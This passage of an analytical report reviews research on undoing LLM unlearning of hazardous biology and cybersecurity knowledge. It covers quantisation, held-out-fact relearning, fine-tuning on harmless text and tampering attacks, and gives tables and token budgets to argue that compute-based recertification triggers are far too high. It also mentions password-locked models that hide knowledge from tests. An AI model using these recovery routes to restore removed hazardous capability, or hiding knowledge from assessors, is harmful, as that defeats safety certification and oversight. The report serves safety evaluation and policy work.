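A compute trigger is safest when the removal erased the knowledge. Restoring it should then take about as much compute as teaching it, so a small fine-tune is little concern, though a threshold of a third of the original compute would still be far too high for a single subject. If the removal only hid the knowledge, the certificate rests on tests that failed to find it, and a high threshold lets that mistake persist. Adopting a compute trigger therefore means assuming an answer to whether the knowledge was erased or hidden, which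 is the hardest question for the assessor to settle.

### Quantisation, a change with no training

Quantisation can sometimes bring removed knowledge back without any training. Developers usually store each weight as a 16-bit number. Quantisation replaces these with less precise numbers, such as 8-bit or 4-bit ones, so that the model takes less memory and runs on cheaper hardware. With 4 bits, the software rounds each weight to one of only 16 possible values.

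Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested how quantization affects unlearned models in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024, published at ICLR 2025). They started with models fine-tuned on two sets of text, BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels, then applied standard unlearning methods. Gradient ascent runs training in reverse, making the text to be forgotten less probable. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats that text as an example of what not to write. The researchers combined each method with a constraint to protect the model's other abilities, either further training on text it should keep or a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on that text.

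One of their tests gives the model the start of a passage and scores how closely its continuation matches the real text. A higher score means that it remembers more. These are the scores for the novels:

| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent, further training on kept text | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, penalty for departing from the original | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
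| NPO, further training on kept text | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO, penalty for departing from the original | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| Never fine-tuned on the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |

Quantisation had no effect on the control model in the last row, which had never learned the novels, so the text that reappeared in the other models must have survived the unlearning. At full precision, models unlearned by methods with constraints retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, compared with 83% at 4 bits. On the news articles, two more sophisticated ways of rounding to 4 bits, GPTQ and AWQ, gave much the same results as simple rounding. Knowledge removed by gradient ascent without a constraint did not return after quantisation, but only because the method had destroyed the model, which also scored zero on the material it was meant to keep.

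Zhang and colleagues explain the result by how little unlearning changes the weights. To avoid damaging the model, developers make very small adjustments, and rounding can wipe these out. With N-bit rounding, a weight w becomes

Q(w) = Δ · Round(w / Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

Δ is the gap between neighbouring permitted values. If the largest weight is 200, which is unrealistically large but keeps the arithmetic simple, the gap is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 30 to 33. At 4 bits both values round to 25, so the change disappears. At 8 bits they round to about 29.7 and 32.8, so most of the change remains. If this happens throughout the model, quantising the unlearned version to 4 bits produces almost the same file as quantising the original, from which the text was never removed.

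Later measurements also suggest that rounding to 4 bits erases most of the weight changes made by unlearning. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that after standard unlearning more than 99.9% of weights round to the same 4-bit value as before. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, found typical changes 47 to 828 times smaller than the narrowest gap between 4-bit values. Not all the changes disappear, because a weight already near a rounding boundary can cross it after a small change, and its rounded value then moves by the full gap. If weights are spread evenly between boundaries, changes of that size would push between one weight in 828 and one in 47 across a boundary. In an 8-billion-parameter model that is at least about 10 million weights, so some of the unlearning could survive.

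### Replies to the quantisation result

The main experiment used news articles and novels, which are quite different from hazardous biology. The models had also learned those texts in a recent round of fine-tuning, whereas a model learns biology throughout its original training. Zhang and colleagues also tested facts about famous people, which models presumably learn during original training, and found that 4-bit rounding restored less of the removed knowledge. The score on direct questions was 76.4 before unlearning. Rounding raised it from 27.6 to 49.3 after gradient ascent, and only from 36.1 to 42.7 after NPO.

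RMU was also tested, but only on the novels. Quantisation raised the model's score for continuing passages from 14.2 to 50.5. But after RMU, the full-precision model had also scored zero on the material it was supposed to keep, and quantisation raised that score to 41.8. This looks more like the general recovery of a broken model than the failure of a well-targeted removal.

Researchers have reported much smaller effects on WMDP. *KUDA* (2026), which introduces a removal method of the same name, reports that rounding to 4 or 8 bits brought no consistent recovery. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) compared the order of unlearning and compression on WMDP and found that developers should generally unlearn before compressing, because removal tends to work worse on a compressed model.

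Sadhu and colleagues tested existing methods and got less reassuring results. Every gradient-based method they tried lost some of its effect on WMDP's biology questions when the model was quantized to 4 bits. The loss was modest, up to 5 percentage points according to their abstract and 6 to 7 according to their introduction. The methods that held up mostly did so because they had barely changed the model. The researchers work at a company laboratory and are proposing their own fix, which may affect how they describe the problem, but a difference of a few points on a four-option test could still matter to an assessor with a strict passing score.

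It isn't clear which difference between the benchmarks explains the contrast. Reciting a novel is a more sensitive test than choosing among four answers, and could detect a partial return of knowledge that multiple choice misses. Knowledge from recent fine-tuning may also be easier to hide than knowledge from the original training, or the removal methods may have changed the weights by different amounts. For hazardous knowledge, quantisation looks like a weaker threat than fine-tuning. *RepSelect* (2026) compared several attacks on WMDP's biology questions, including 4-bit and 8-bit quantisation, and found that fine-tuning on related data was the strongest attack against every removal method tested.

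Researchers have also proposed ways to make removal survive rounding, most of which involve larger or more concentrated changes to the weights. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate and updated only the parts of the model most relevant to the text. For NPO with further training on kept text, this cut the 4-bit score on the novels from 66.0 to 0.0. But the method was very sensitive to its settings, and one combination reduced the model's score on a truthfulness test from 35.1 to 0.2. Sadhu and colleagues select part of the model and enlarge any change there that is too small to survive rounding. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) more simply concentrates the unlearning in an adapter and merges it into the model before quantising. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) looks for solutions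 that small disturbances to the weights affect less, and reports better results on MUSE, the benchmark that contains the news articles and novels.

### What quantisation means for a compute trigger

Even if quantisation rarely restores hazardous knowledge, it shows a limit of compute triggers. Simple rounding uses no training tokens, so D is zero, the formula gives zero FLOP, and no positive threshold on training compute would apply. Counting the rounding itself as training would make little difference. At about three operations per weight, rounding an 8-billion-parameter model takes roughly as much arithmetic as the model uses to read two tokens.

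The European Commission treats a version that the original provider quantises as the same model, which is reasonable for assigning duties. A removal certificate would have to distinguish between the two, because a quantised file has different weights and may contain different knowledge. Quantisation is much easier to anticipate than fine-tuning because only a few formats are popular. An assessor could produce and test the common 4-bit and 8-bit versions before issuing the certificate, then list their fingerprints on it.

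## Telling restored knowledge from newly taught knowledge

Suppose a certified model can't answer questions about hazardous biology until someone fine-tunes it. The knowledge may have been in the weights all along, and fine-tuning only made it usable again, which is called relearning. Or the fine-tuning data may have contained the answers, and the model learned them as any other model would.

Whether fine-tuning restored the knowledge or newly taught it, the model in use no longer matches its certificate. If the knowledge was restored, the certificate was wrong about removal, and every copy of the certified file still contains it. If the new data taught it, the assessor was right about the original file, and only the changed copy needs another assessment. The distinction also affects who gains, because a person needs documents containing hazardous facts to teach them to a model, whereas someone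 who restores them may obtain facts they never had.

A test score alone often can't show whether fine-tuning restored knowledge or taught it anew. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) made a 6-billion-parameter model unlearn a set of texts, then fine-tuned it once on those texts. With several removal methods, accuracy on the texts returned to about 77%, close to the original 78.9%. But the fine-tuning texts contained the answers, so Xu and colleagues had to examine the model's internal representations to argue that the knowledge had survived.

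### The held-out-facts test

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) introduces a test that avoids this problem. The tester starts with facts that the model knows and that can't be worked out from one another. The developer tries to remove all of them from the model. The tester then fine-tunes the model on some of the facts, called T, and asks about the rest, called V. Since T doesn't reveal the answers to V, if the model now gets V right, that knowledge must still have been in its weights after unlearning.

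In an invented example, a model knows the year in which each of 100 lighthouses was first lit, and a developer makes it unlearn all 100. It now gets 5 right when asked about 20 of them, with four possible years per question, which is the average score for guessing. The tester fine-tunes it on the other 80 and asks about the 20 again. If it still gets about 5, there is no sign of hidden knowledge. If it gets 16, luck is a very unlikely explanation, because a guesser would do that well less than once in a million attempts.

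The example depends on the dates being independent of each other. If engineers had built the lighthouses in order from south to north, a model could learn the pattern from the 80 dates and estimate the remaining ones without having known them.

Deeb and Roger also define removal formally. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights after the original training and U the unlearning process. The information is gone when

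I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In words, a person who inspected the unlearned weights would be no better at guessing the answer than a person who hadn't seen them. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. After a perfect removal, the weights would look the same whichever year was true.

The test can prove that knowledge survived, but not that it was removed. If a method hid every fact in a different part of the model, uncovering T might leave V hidden. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, a post about the work, Roger describes a worse possibility: a model that resists fine-tuning and recalls the hazardous facts only when the prompt contains a password. The test would wrongly pass such a model.

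### The results

Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and four sets of questions:

- Years has major events of the twentieth century and their dates.
- MMLU is the broad academic exam, which they sorted into ten groups of subjects with little in common.
- WMDP-Deduped has 785 of WMDP's 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions. They removed questions that test skills, and any that looked similar to another question.
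- Random Birthdays has invented people with random birth years. The model couldn't have known these, so they fine-tuned it on them first.

The study tested three removal methods: RMU, gradient ascent combined with further training on kept text, and training on wrong answers. It used settings that reduced the model's accuracy on material it was meant to keep by no more than 5%.

For each run, they fine-tuned on 628 questions and tested on 157 others. They tried six learning rates, with up to six passes through the data, and reported the best result. If a question takes 200 tokens, six passes come to about 750,000 tokens, almost the same number as in the 500-example fine-tune that used 6.5 million times less compute than the one-third criterion.

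On the three sets of facts from the original training, the unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy. Deeb and Roger call this 88% of "pre-unlearning accuracy" in the abstract, but they divide the unlearned model's score on V after fine-tuning by the original model's score on V after the same fine-tuning. This is fairer, since fine-tuning may improve how well both models take tests. The ratio doesn't correct for guessing. If the original model scored 65%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 57%, and a model with none of the knowledge would have a "recovery rate" of 38% from guessing. Measured from the guessing level, about 80% of the knowledge would have returned.

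On the Years dataset, Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until the model's accuracy on material it was supposed to keep had dropped to 25%, but fine-tuning still brought back most of the dates.

In the MMLU runs, Deeb and Roger removed five groups of subjects from a model, fine-tuned it on four and tested it on the fifth. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes the runs as showing that fine-tuning on an unrelated subject such as chemistry could undo the unlearning of business. That is true, but the model had unlearned chemistry too. The result suggests that a single obstacle blocked access to all five groups. It doesn't show that fine-tuning on chemistry would restore business knowledge in a model that had unlearned business but not chemistry.

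Results differed on Random Birthdays, where RMU's recovery rate was high again but the other two methods' rates were below 35%. Since no score exceeds 100%, those models got less than 35% of V right after fine-tuning, which is not far above guessing. An earlier version of the paper reported recovery here too, but a reviewer's question revealed that some names appeared twice with different birthdays. With the duplicates removed, fine-tuning mostly failed to restore the knowledge. Deeb and Roger suspect that a brief fine-tune teaches facts shallowly and is easy to reverse. Experiments that teach a model invented facts and then remove them may therefore make unlearning look more reliable than it is for hazardous knowledge.

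They also tested whether the method can find knowledge that is definitely present. They taught a model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and applied unlearning only to the second half, so the facts had to still be in the frozen layers. Unlearning reduced accuracy from 98% to 35%, and fine-tuning on other birthdays raised it to 83%.

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B. The scores below are percentages on facts that were not in the fine-tuning data.

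| Facts | Original | After RMU | RMU, after fine-tuning on other facts | A more resistant method, after the same fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP cybersecurity | 57.6 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 31.6 |
| WMDP biology | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 26.4 |
| Years | 68.4 | 33.0 | 64.3 | 30.9 |

By this count, about 90% of the accuracy lost to RMU came back in cybersecurity and 62% in biology. The biology removal was also crude, cutting the model's MMLU score from 65.1 to 45.5.

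The test's results can also favour an unlearning method. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports on a model that had unlearned five topics. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on two of them, the model answered only 9 of 60 questions about the other three.

### Models that never had the knowledge

The held-out-facts test is valid only if T teaches nothing about V. Deeb and Roger checked this on Random Birthdays by fine-tuning a model that had not been trained on the birthdays. The best score they got on V was 31.2%, against 25% for guessing. Some of that small excess probably comes from picking the best of many runs.

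They couldn't do the same for WMDP, because they had no comparable model that had never read about biology or computer security. The questions might share giveaways, such as the correct option often being the longest, and fine-tuning could teach a model to exploit them. The last column of the table is some evidence against this. The models in that column were fine-tuned on the same data and tested on the same questions, yet they ended close to the guessing level, although their general ability was nearly intact. If the data had taught the answers or some trick for finding them, those models should have improved much more.

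Another control is a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) used this control, which was practical because its models were small image classifiers. The unwanted data was a group of unusual aeroplane pictures. After unlearning, accuracy on these pictures was about 50%. Fine-tuning only on the pictures the model was supposed to keep raised that accuracy to nearly 100% for many unlearning methods, while the retrained model stayed at 50% under the same treatment. The difference was small for typical aeroplanes, which a classifier can recognise without having trained on those particular pictures.

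Comparing an unlearned model with one retrained without the removed data matters because a model can improve quickly at something it never learned. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) tested image classifiers retrained without one class. One relearning attack raised their accuracy on that class from zero to 66% on average, while a model unlearned with a method called SCRUB reached only 24%. Taken alone, the 66% would look like restored knowledge, even though the retrained models had never been trained on the class. *UNO* (2025) made the same comparison for image generators, with one run per model. Every unlearned model regained less than the retrained model gained on handwritten digits, and more on faces.

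Retraining a large language model is too expensive, so telling restored knowledge from newly taught knowledge depends mostly on the held-out-facts test. One commenter on Roger's post doubted that the test could separate them, suggesting that even a perfect removal of everything about Harry Potter might leave a Potter-shaped hole in the model, so that a little fine-tuning would bring back even the facts it didn't include. Roger replied that a hole so easy to fill would hardly reassure anyone worried about misuse. I(U(θ); Y) is a stricter standard. If the shape of the hole reveals the missing facts, the weights still carry information about them, and the removal was incomplete.

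### Why a few training steps can be enough

RMU can hide thousands of facts by altering three layers so that they scramble all text on the removed subject. Fine-tuning on each biology question in T pushes those layers back towards normal, and once they recover, the model can also answer questions in V. If unlearning had erased each fact separately, training on some facts would not restore the others.

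*Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* (2026), a small project from an AI safety course, tested this more directly. It compared the activations of Llama 3 8B before and after RMU, found the average direction in which they differed on biology text, and removed that direction as the model ran. Accuracy on WMDP biology rose from 28.0% to 53.9%, compared with 73.2% before unlearning. Removing random directions had no such effect. Because the method involved no training and removed the same direction for every question, it probably didn't supply the answers.

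Xiao and colleagues have a more general account. They measured the directions in which a model's activations vary across the text to be forgotten. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation, and many minor ones account for the rest. Unlearning mostly changes the dominant directions, and fine-tuning often reversed more than 90% of that change. Their approximation for the share of the change that fine-tuning undoes along direction k is

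recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σₖ² · T)

where σₖ² is the variance along that direction, T here is the number of fine-tuning steps and c is a constant. Suppose c·σₖ² is 0.5 for a dominant direction and a hundredth of that for a minor one. After 10 steps, fine-tuning has undone 99% of the change in the first and 5% in the second.

The formula comes from a simplified linear model of training, and the evidence for it is mixed. When Xiao and colleagues steered a removal method away from the dominant directions, much less knowledge came back than when they steered it away from as many random ones. But steering plain RMU away from the dominant directions lowered the cybersecurity score after fine-tuning only from 54.6 to 53.9. The directions probably explain only part of why knowledge comes back.

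Siddiqui and colleagues found similar evidence in the weights. Unlearned classifiers were easier to restore when their weights had stayed close to the original model's. That fits the quantisation results, since weights that barely changed during unlearning are still close to those that held the removed knowledge, and fine-tuning needs to change them only slightly to restore it.

Large internal changes don't guarantee that a model will resist relearning either. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) compared 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found that those whose representations of the removed subject changed more tended to recover more, partly because models that barely changed had little to recover. Some others resisted relearning only because their general abilities had collapsed.

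### Whether only the answer format came back

Deeb and Roger used multiple-choice questions for both fine-tuning and testing. Perhaps unlearning had only made the models bad at picking a letter, and fine-tuning retaught them that skill.

Unlearning damages a model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions in the required format. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) found that after RMU, Zephyr-7B gave a bare A, B, C or D only 40% of the time. Those answers were right about 40% of the time. Counting the rest as random guesses gives an overall score of about 31%, against 66.5% for the original model. If every answer had been in the right format and equally accurate, the score would have been 40%, so format accounts for roughly a quarter of the drop. Jang and colleagues also scored the models by which letter they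 rated most probable, regardless of what they wrote, and the results largely agreed.

Another problem with the objection is that learning to answer with a letter doesn't teach a model which letter is right. The model that had never seen the birthdays stayed near 25% despite plenty of practice with the format. If an unlearned model only needed to learn the format to answer correctly, it still had the knowledge and the removal had failed.

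Yoon and colleagues found that a model could recover unlearned knowledge on a test that wasn't multiple choice. After the model had unlearned ten invented authors, they fine-tuned it on questions about other authors. These questions had the same form as the test, "What is the full name of the author born in…", and the model produced the missing names again. Fine-tuning on questions about the ten authors' birthplaces and jobs worked less well, even though those questions included the names. The form of the fine-tuning data can therefore matter a great deal for reaching hidden knowledge. The names must have come from the weights, because the score counted only exact full names, which nobody could guess.

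### Benchmark recovery and the ability to cause harm

Choosing the right answer to a multiple-choice question is easier than explaining it, and far easier than using it in a laboratory. In the experiment that removed one direction from the activations, the experimenter read a sample of the model's written answers to questions where its choice had changed. Only 40% of the correct answers had reasoning that supported them for RMU, and 47% for a variant of RMU. Most of the others contradicted themselves or gave no relevant support. Lasting damage from unlearning explains part of this, since only about 60% of the explanations were sound even on questions the models had got right throughout. The samples were small, but they suggest that a WMDP score can overstate how much usable knowledge has returned.

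The held-out-facts test is similarly limited because it needs facts that a tester can separate. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that it doesn't cover skills such as programming, and planning an experiment or adapting an attack to a new network is presumably closer to a skill than to a fact. None of these experiments measured whether a person with the restored model could do anything dangerous that they couldn't do without it.

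This weakens any claim that a small fine-tune makes a model dangerous, but it does much less to support the certificate. The assessor would have certified removal because the WMDP score was low. If a high score after fine-tuning is poor evidence that the danger has returned, the assessor also had poor evidence that it was gone. Anyone calling the restored model harmless would need a better measure of harm, and would have to apply it to the certified model too.

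## Restoring knowledge with data on the removed subject

Deeb and Roger fine-tuned their models on multiple-choice questions, which few companies would do. A hospital or a security firm would be more likely to use documents about its field, such as papers, manuals or code. Several groups have tested whether text like this restores unlearned knowledge, starting with the WMDP team.

### Early tests in 2024

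Li and colleagues tested relearning in the first release of their paper, which used CUT, the forerunner of RMU. They had trouble fine-tuning Zephyr-7B on raw text because it had already been trained to follow instructions, so they switched to Mistral-7B, the model Zephyr is based on. After applying CUT, they fine-tuned Mistral on a cybersecurity corpus until the loss levelled off. Its performance on WMDP's cybersecurity questions recovered, and they concluded that CUT doesn't prevent relearning in models with open weights. CUT had lowered Zephyr's score on the same questions from 42.9% to 24.9%.

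The paper doesn't give the number of fine-tuning examples or steps, and it is inconsistent about the data. The main text names the "retain corpus", which the researchers collected from GitHub by searching for ordinary topics such as databases and operating systems. The chart's caption names the "forget set", which contains passages on offensive hacking. If they used the forget set, the model may have learned some answers from it.

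Another remark in the same paper suggests that the harmless corpus might have been enough to restore the knowledge. Li and colleagues found that removal worked better when the ordinary text in the retain loss was unlike the hazardous text, "so as not to relearn the unlearned knowledge". They therefore used Wikipedia articles instead of their harmless biology and computing texts, which had apparently been undoing the removal as it happened.

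Later in 2024, Hu and colleagues distinguished between fine-tuning with a small part of the removed text and fine-tuning with only harmless public text on the same subject.

In the first experiment, the researchers used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. They taught a small model, Phi-1.5, about the authors, then used gradient ascent to remove its knowledge of ten of them. Next, they fine-tuned the model on questions that mentioned only one book by each author and asked it for the other titles. After light unlearning, the model named a missing book more than 70% of the time. Heavier unlearning made this harder. As a control, they gave the same fine-tuning to a copy of Phi-1.5 that had never been taught about the authors, and it named none of the missing books.

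Longer fine-tuning didn't always restore more knowledge. Beyond 40 steps, the success rate fell regardless of how heavy the unlearning had been. In one example, the model couldn't name the book after 15 steps and could after 30, but after 48 it made up a title that resembled the one in the fine-tuning data. This contradicts the assumption behind compute triggers that a larger run does more to invalidate a certificate.

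### Harmless public text

The second situation is closer to what a company would do. Hu and colleagues used five methods to remove biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B and Llama 3 8B. They picked 15 WMDP questions and had GPT-4 write at least 800 words of general background on each question's topics, drawing on public articles. GPT-4 then removed anything that answered the question. They fine-tuned the unlearned models on these texts for one or two epochs.

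In the test, the models answered 70 WMDP questions without seeing the answer options, and GPT-4 graded the replies from 1 to 10. The background texts were written for 15 questions, so at least 55 of the 70 had no text written for them. The table gives Zephyr's average grades in a version of the experiment where the unlearning used a low-rank adapter. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent with further training on kept text.

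| Removal method | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After fine-tuning on background text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 5.92 | 1.67 | 5.20 |
| Gradient difference | 5.92 | 1.09 | 5.20 |
| NPO | 5.92 | 1.00 | 5.08 |

These grades probably overstate how much hazardous knowledge returned. GPT-4 graded how well each reply addressed the question, and many of the unlearned models' replies were gibberish. A model that resumes writing fluent English about the subject will gain several points even if it reveals nothing specific, and one fine-tuned model got 6 for a generic essay.

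Multiple-choice scores depend less on fluency. Hu and colleagues compared several kinds of text on a model unlearned with gradient ascent:

| Fine-tuning text | WMDP accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 24.7% |
| Gibberish | 25.1% |
| Background on the subject, in German | 43.8% |
| Background on the subject, in English | 47.8% |

The German text did almost as well as the English text, even though it shares few words with the English questions. So the recovery seems to have come mostly from the subject matter rather than similar wording. The comparison with gibberish also shows that fine-tuning by itself wasn't enough to restore the knowledge.

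Hu and colleagues checked that their fine-tuning data didn't teach the answers in the experiments with invented authors and Harry Potter. They didn't check this in the WMDP experiment, probably because, like Deeb and Roger, they had no suitable control model. They relied instead on the GPT-4 filter, which may have missed some answers. But fifteen background texts could hardly contain enough missed answers to raise accuracy by 23 percentage points on such a broad benchmark.

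Results for RMU depended on the test. Zephyr's multiple-choice accuracy fell from 51.8% to 30.9% after RMU and returned to 48.1% after fine-tuning on the background texts. But its average grade for written answers rose only from 1.89 to 2.24, because the model mostly kept repeating a single token. When Hu and colleagues reset the layer RMU had corrupted and then fine-tuned the model, the grade reached 4.84, though multiple-choice accuracy was lower, at 40.3%. Someone who fine-tuned an RMU model for ordinary purposes wouldn't reset that layer, so they might restore the multiple-choice score, which would make a certificate based on it false, without getting a model that could explain much.

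### Eight removal methods and a single training step

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough of these experiments. The researchers removed hazardous biology knowledge from Llama 3 8B Instruct with eight methods, each using 1,600 passages of up to 512 tokens from the WMDP forget set. They then tried to recover the knowledge by searching for prompts that would draw it out and by tampering with the model itself, which included fine-tuning it, deleting weights or disturbing its activations. Fine-tuning was especially effective.

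Before unlearning, the model scored 70% on WMDP biology and 64% on MMLU.

| Removal method | WMDP biology after unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | MMLU after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 52% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 59% |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 60% |
| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% | 59% |
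| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 59% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 61% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% | 54% |
| PullBack & proJect | 31% | 32% | 64% | 63% |

An assessor limited to prompts would have found at most 39% and might have certified any of these models. Only TAR resisted tampering, but Che and colleagues gave it little credit because the model's output was often not fluent.

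Che and colleagues say in their abstract that leading unlearning methods "can easily be undone within 16 steps of fine-tuning", and in the main text that no run used more than 128 examples. But four of the nine fine-tuning runs in their list of settings used 400 examples and took 25 or 50 steps. Some of the highest scores in the table may therefore come from runs longer than 16 steps.

A slightly weaker version of the claim holds, because the other five runs used 64 examples and took between 1 and 16 steps. The shortest run made one pass over harmless biology passages and updated the weights once. That update raised accuracy on WMDP biology by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight unlearning methods. No method had lowered accuracy by more than 46 points, so the update restored over half of the lost accuracy for those six.

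The update is also good evidence of relearning rather than new learning. The passages came from general biology papers in the WMDP retain set. Li and colleagues left every paper in the forget set out of the retain set and used keywords to exclude hazardous topics. At 512 tokens each, 64 passages contain at most 33,000 tokens, roughly a third of a novel. A model is very unlikely to learn a quarter of the answers in WMDP biology from a single update on text that avoids the subject.

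Che and colleagues also had access to a separate test of dual-use biology from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The models' scores on WMDP and on this test were moderately correlated (r = 0.64). But after controlling for that correlation, a model's gain on WMDP under most kinds of tampering did little to predict its performance on the institute's test. This is another reason not to equate a recovered WMDP score with a recovered ability to do harm.

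### Newer and larger models

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, from September 2026, mostly confirms these results on models of similar size. It tests many unlearned versions of four models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Zephyr-7B, with the same relearning budget for each version. Sixteen versions regained more than 5 percentage points on the removed subject. Models unlearned with the methods that had looked best before fine-tuning tended to regain the most. Zephyr with RMU started close to chance and regained about 28 points.

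Some of the other gains came from repairing a damaged model, which is not relearning in the usual sense. Gradient ascent had damaged Zephyr as a whole, and fine-tuning partly repaired it. Zephyr regained 17 points on the removed subject, but its general accuracy also rose, from 26% to 55%. An assessor who looked only at the WMDP score would miss this wider recovery. A certificate for the damaged model would probably not have been worth having anyway, since few people would want to use a model that answers general questions at chance level.

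All the fine-tuning results in this section for models of known size come from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Li and colleagues also unlearned a larger model, Yi-34B, and attacked it with prompts, but they tested fine-tuning only on Mistral-7B. Other groups may have tested larger models. The results here may not apply to the most capable current models, and it is hard to guess how those would differ. A larger model might store its knowledge in more places and so be harder to unlearn properly, or it might have more room to keep hazardous knowledge separate from the rest, which could make removal cleaner.

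The difference would have to be enormous to matter for a compute trigger. If a larger model trained on 15 trillion tokens needed a thousand times as much text to relearn as Che and colleagues used in their single step, it would need 33 million tokens, which is about 150,000 times below the one-third threshold.

### The budgets compared

The table shows each budget as a share of the original training compute, calculated by dividing the number of fine-tuning tokens by the number of original training tokens. None of the studies reports the number of original training tokens, so the shares are based on an assumed 15 trillion, as in the earlier example of a model with 8 billion parameters. The token count for Hu and colleagues is based on assumptions of 800 words per text, about four tokens for every three words, and two passes. The count for Deeb and Roger is based on an assumed 200 tokens per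 question, and the other counts are upper limits.

| Experiment | Fine-tuning data | Steps | Tokens processed | Share of original compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Cybersecurity text, amount not stated | Until the loss levelled off | Unknown | Unknown |
| Hu and colleagues, public text | 15 harmless background texts | About 8, if each text is one example | 32,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Che and colleagues, shortest run | 64 harmless biology passages | 1 | 33,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
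| Che and colleagues, 16-step runs | 64 biology passages, harmless or hazardous | 16 | 66,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Che and colleagues, largest run | 400 hazardous biology passages | 25 | 410,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Deeb and Roger | 628 questions on the removed subject | Up to six passes | 750,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |

The one-third criterion would require a share of 0.33, which is nearly 7 million times the share for the largest budget in the table and about 150 million times the share for the single step. If the assumed 15 trillion tokens were wrong by a factor of ten, these gaps would change by the same factor, but the budgets would still be far too small. If a modifier couldn't find out Zephyr's training size, the fallback threshold of about 790 billion tokens would still be 25 million times what Hu and colleagues used. The shares are slightly too high for the runs that used adapters.

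The phrase "a few hundred examples" describes only some of this evidence. It fits the runs of 400 passages and the TOFU experiment, where the fine-tuning data came from a set of 200 questions and answers. Deeb and Roger used more than 600. The experiments with harmless text used only 15 longer texts in one study and 64 passages in the other. Li and colleagues' test doesn't support any number. An "example" might be one short question or 800 words of background, so tokens are a better unit for comparing the studies. About 30,000 tokens of harmless text can be enough for a large recovery. A trigger would have to be set at about one part in 460 million of the original compute to catch a run that small.

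### Whether only attackers would do this

Most of these papers describe their experiments as attacks. No recertification trigger can restrain people who have downloaded the weights to recover hazardous knowledge, because they don't care whether the model is certified and won't apply for a new certificate. It may therefore seem pointless to judge a trigger by what attackers could do.

The data in several of the experiments could have come from a legitimate project. The 64 passages in Che and colleagues' shortest run were extracts from general biology papers, similar to what a drug company might use to adapt a model to its research. The retain corpus for cybersecurity came from searches for terms such as "web development" and "data structures", and would suit almost any software firm. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, the fine-tuning data was two public articles about flu, one from a US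 government health agency and the other from a chain of clinics. A hospital building a chatbot for patients would use pages like these. Fine-tuning on them raised the score of the model's answer from 1 back to 8, its score before unlearning, though a single answer proves little by itself.

A better version of the objection is that researchers try several configurations and report the one that recovers most, whereas a company chooses its learning rate and number of steps to suit its own task. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates, and the tampering column for the eight removal methods shows the best attack on each. Ordinary fine-tuning would probably restore less on average than these maximums, and might occasionally restore nothing, as with the invented authors, where extra steps made the model overfit.

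There are two reasons to doubt that this makes the certificate reliable. Che and colleagues used the same settings for all eight methods in their single-step run, which worked on six of them, so it didn't depend on careful tuning for each model. Li and colleagues' test is closer to normal practice than the others because they trained until the loss stopped improving. If they used the harmless corpus, as their main text says, a fairly ordinary fine-tune on computing text restored the hacking knowledge. It would be useful to repeat that test with a documented dataset of the size that companies use. A realistic run might include thousands of documents on several subjects, and none of these experiments shows how much knowledge would be left afterward.

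Companies acting in good faith are also the ones a recertification trigger can influence. A medical company that restores its model's virology knowledge will see better results on its own tests and have no reason to suspect a problem. If it then offers the model to the public, a customer could misuse that knowledge without fine-tuning anything. The company would probably obey a rule requiring recertification, but under the one-third criterion the rule wouldn't apply until the company had trained on about 5 trillion tokens.

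## Restoring knowledge by accident with unrelated data

A drug company that fine-tunes an unlearned model on biology papers knows that its data is close to what the developer removed, but a law firm that trains the same model on contracts would have no reason to test for hazardous biology knowledge. If training on contracts could restore that knowledge, a recertification trigger that relied on the modifier's own judgement would fail.

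### Ten "unrelated" examples

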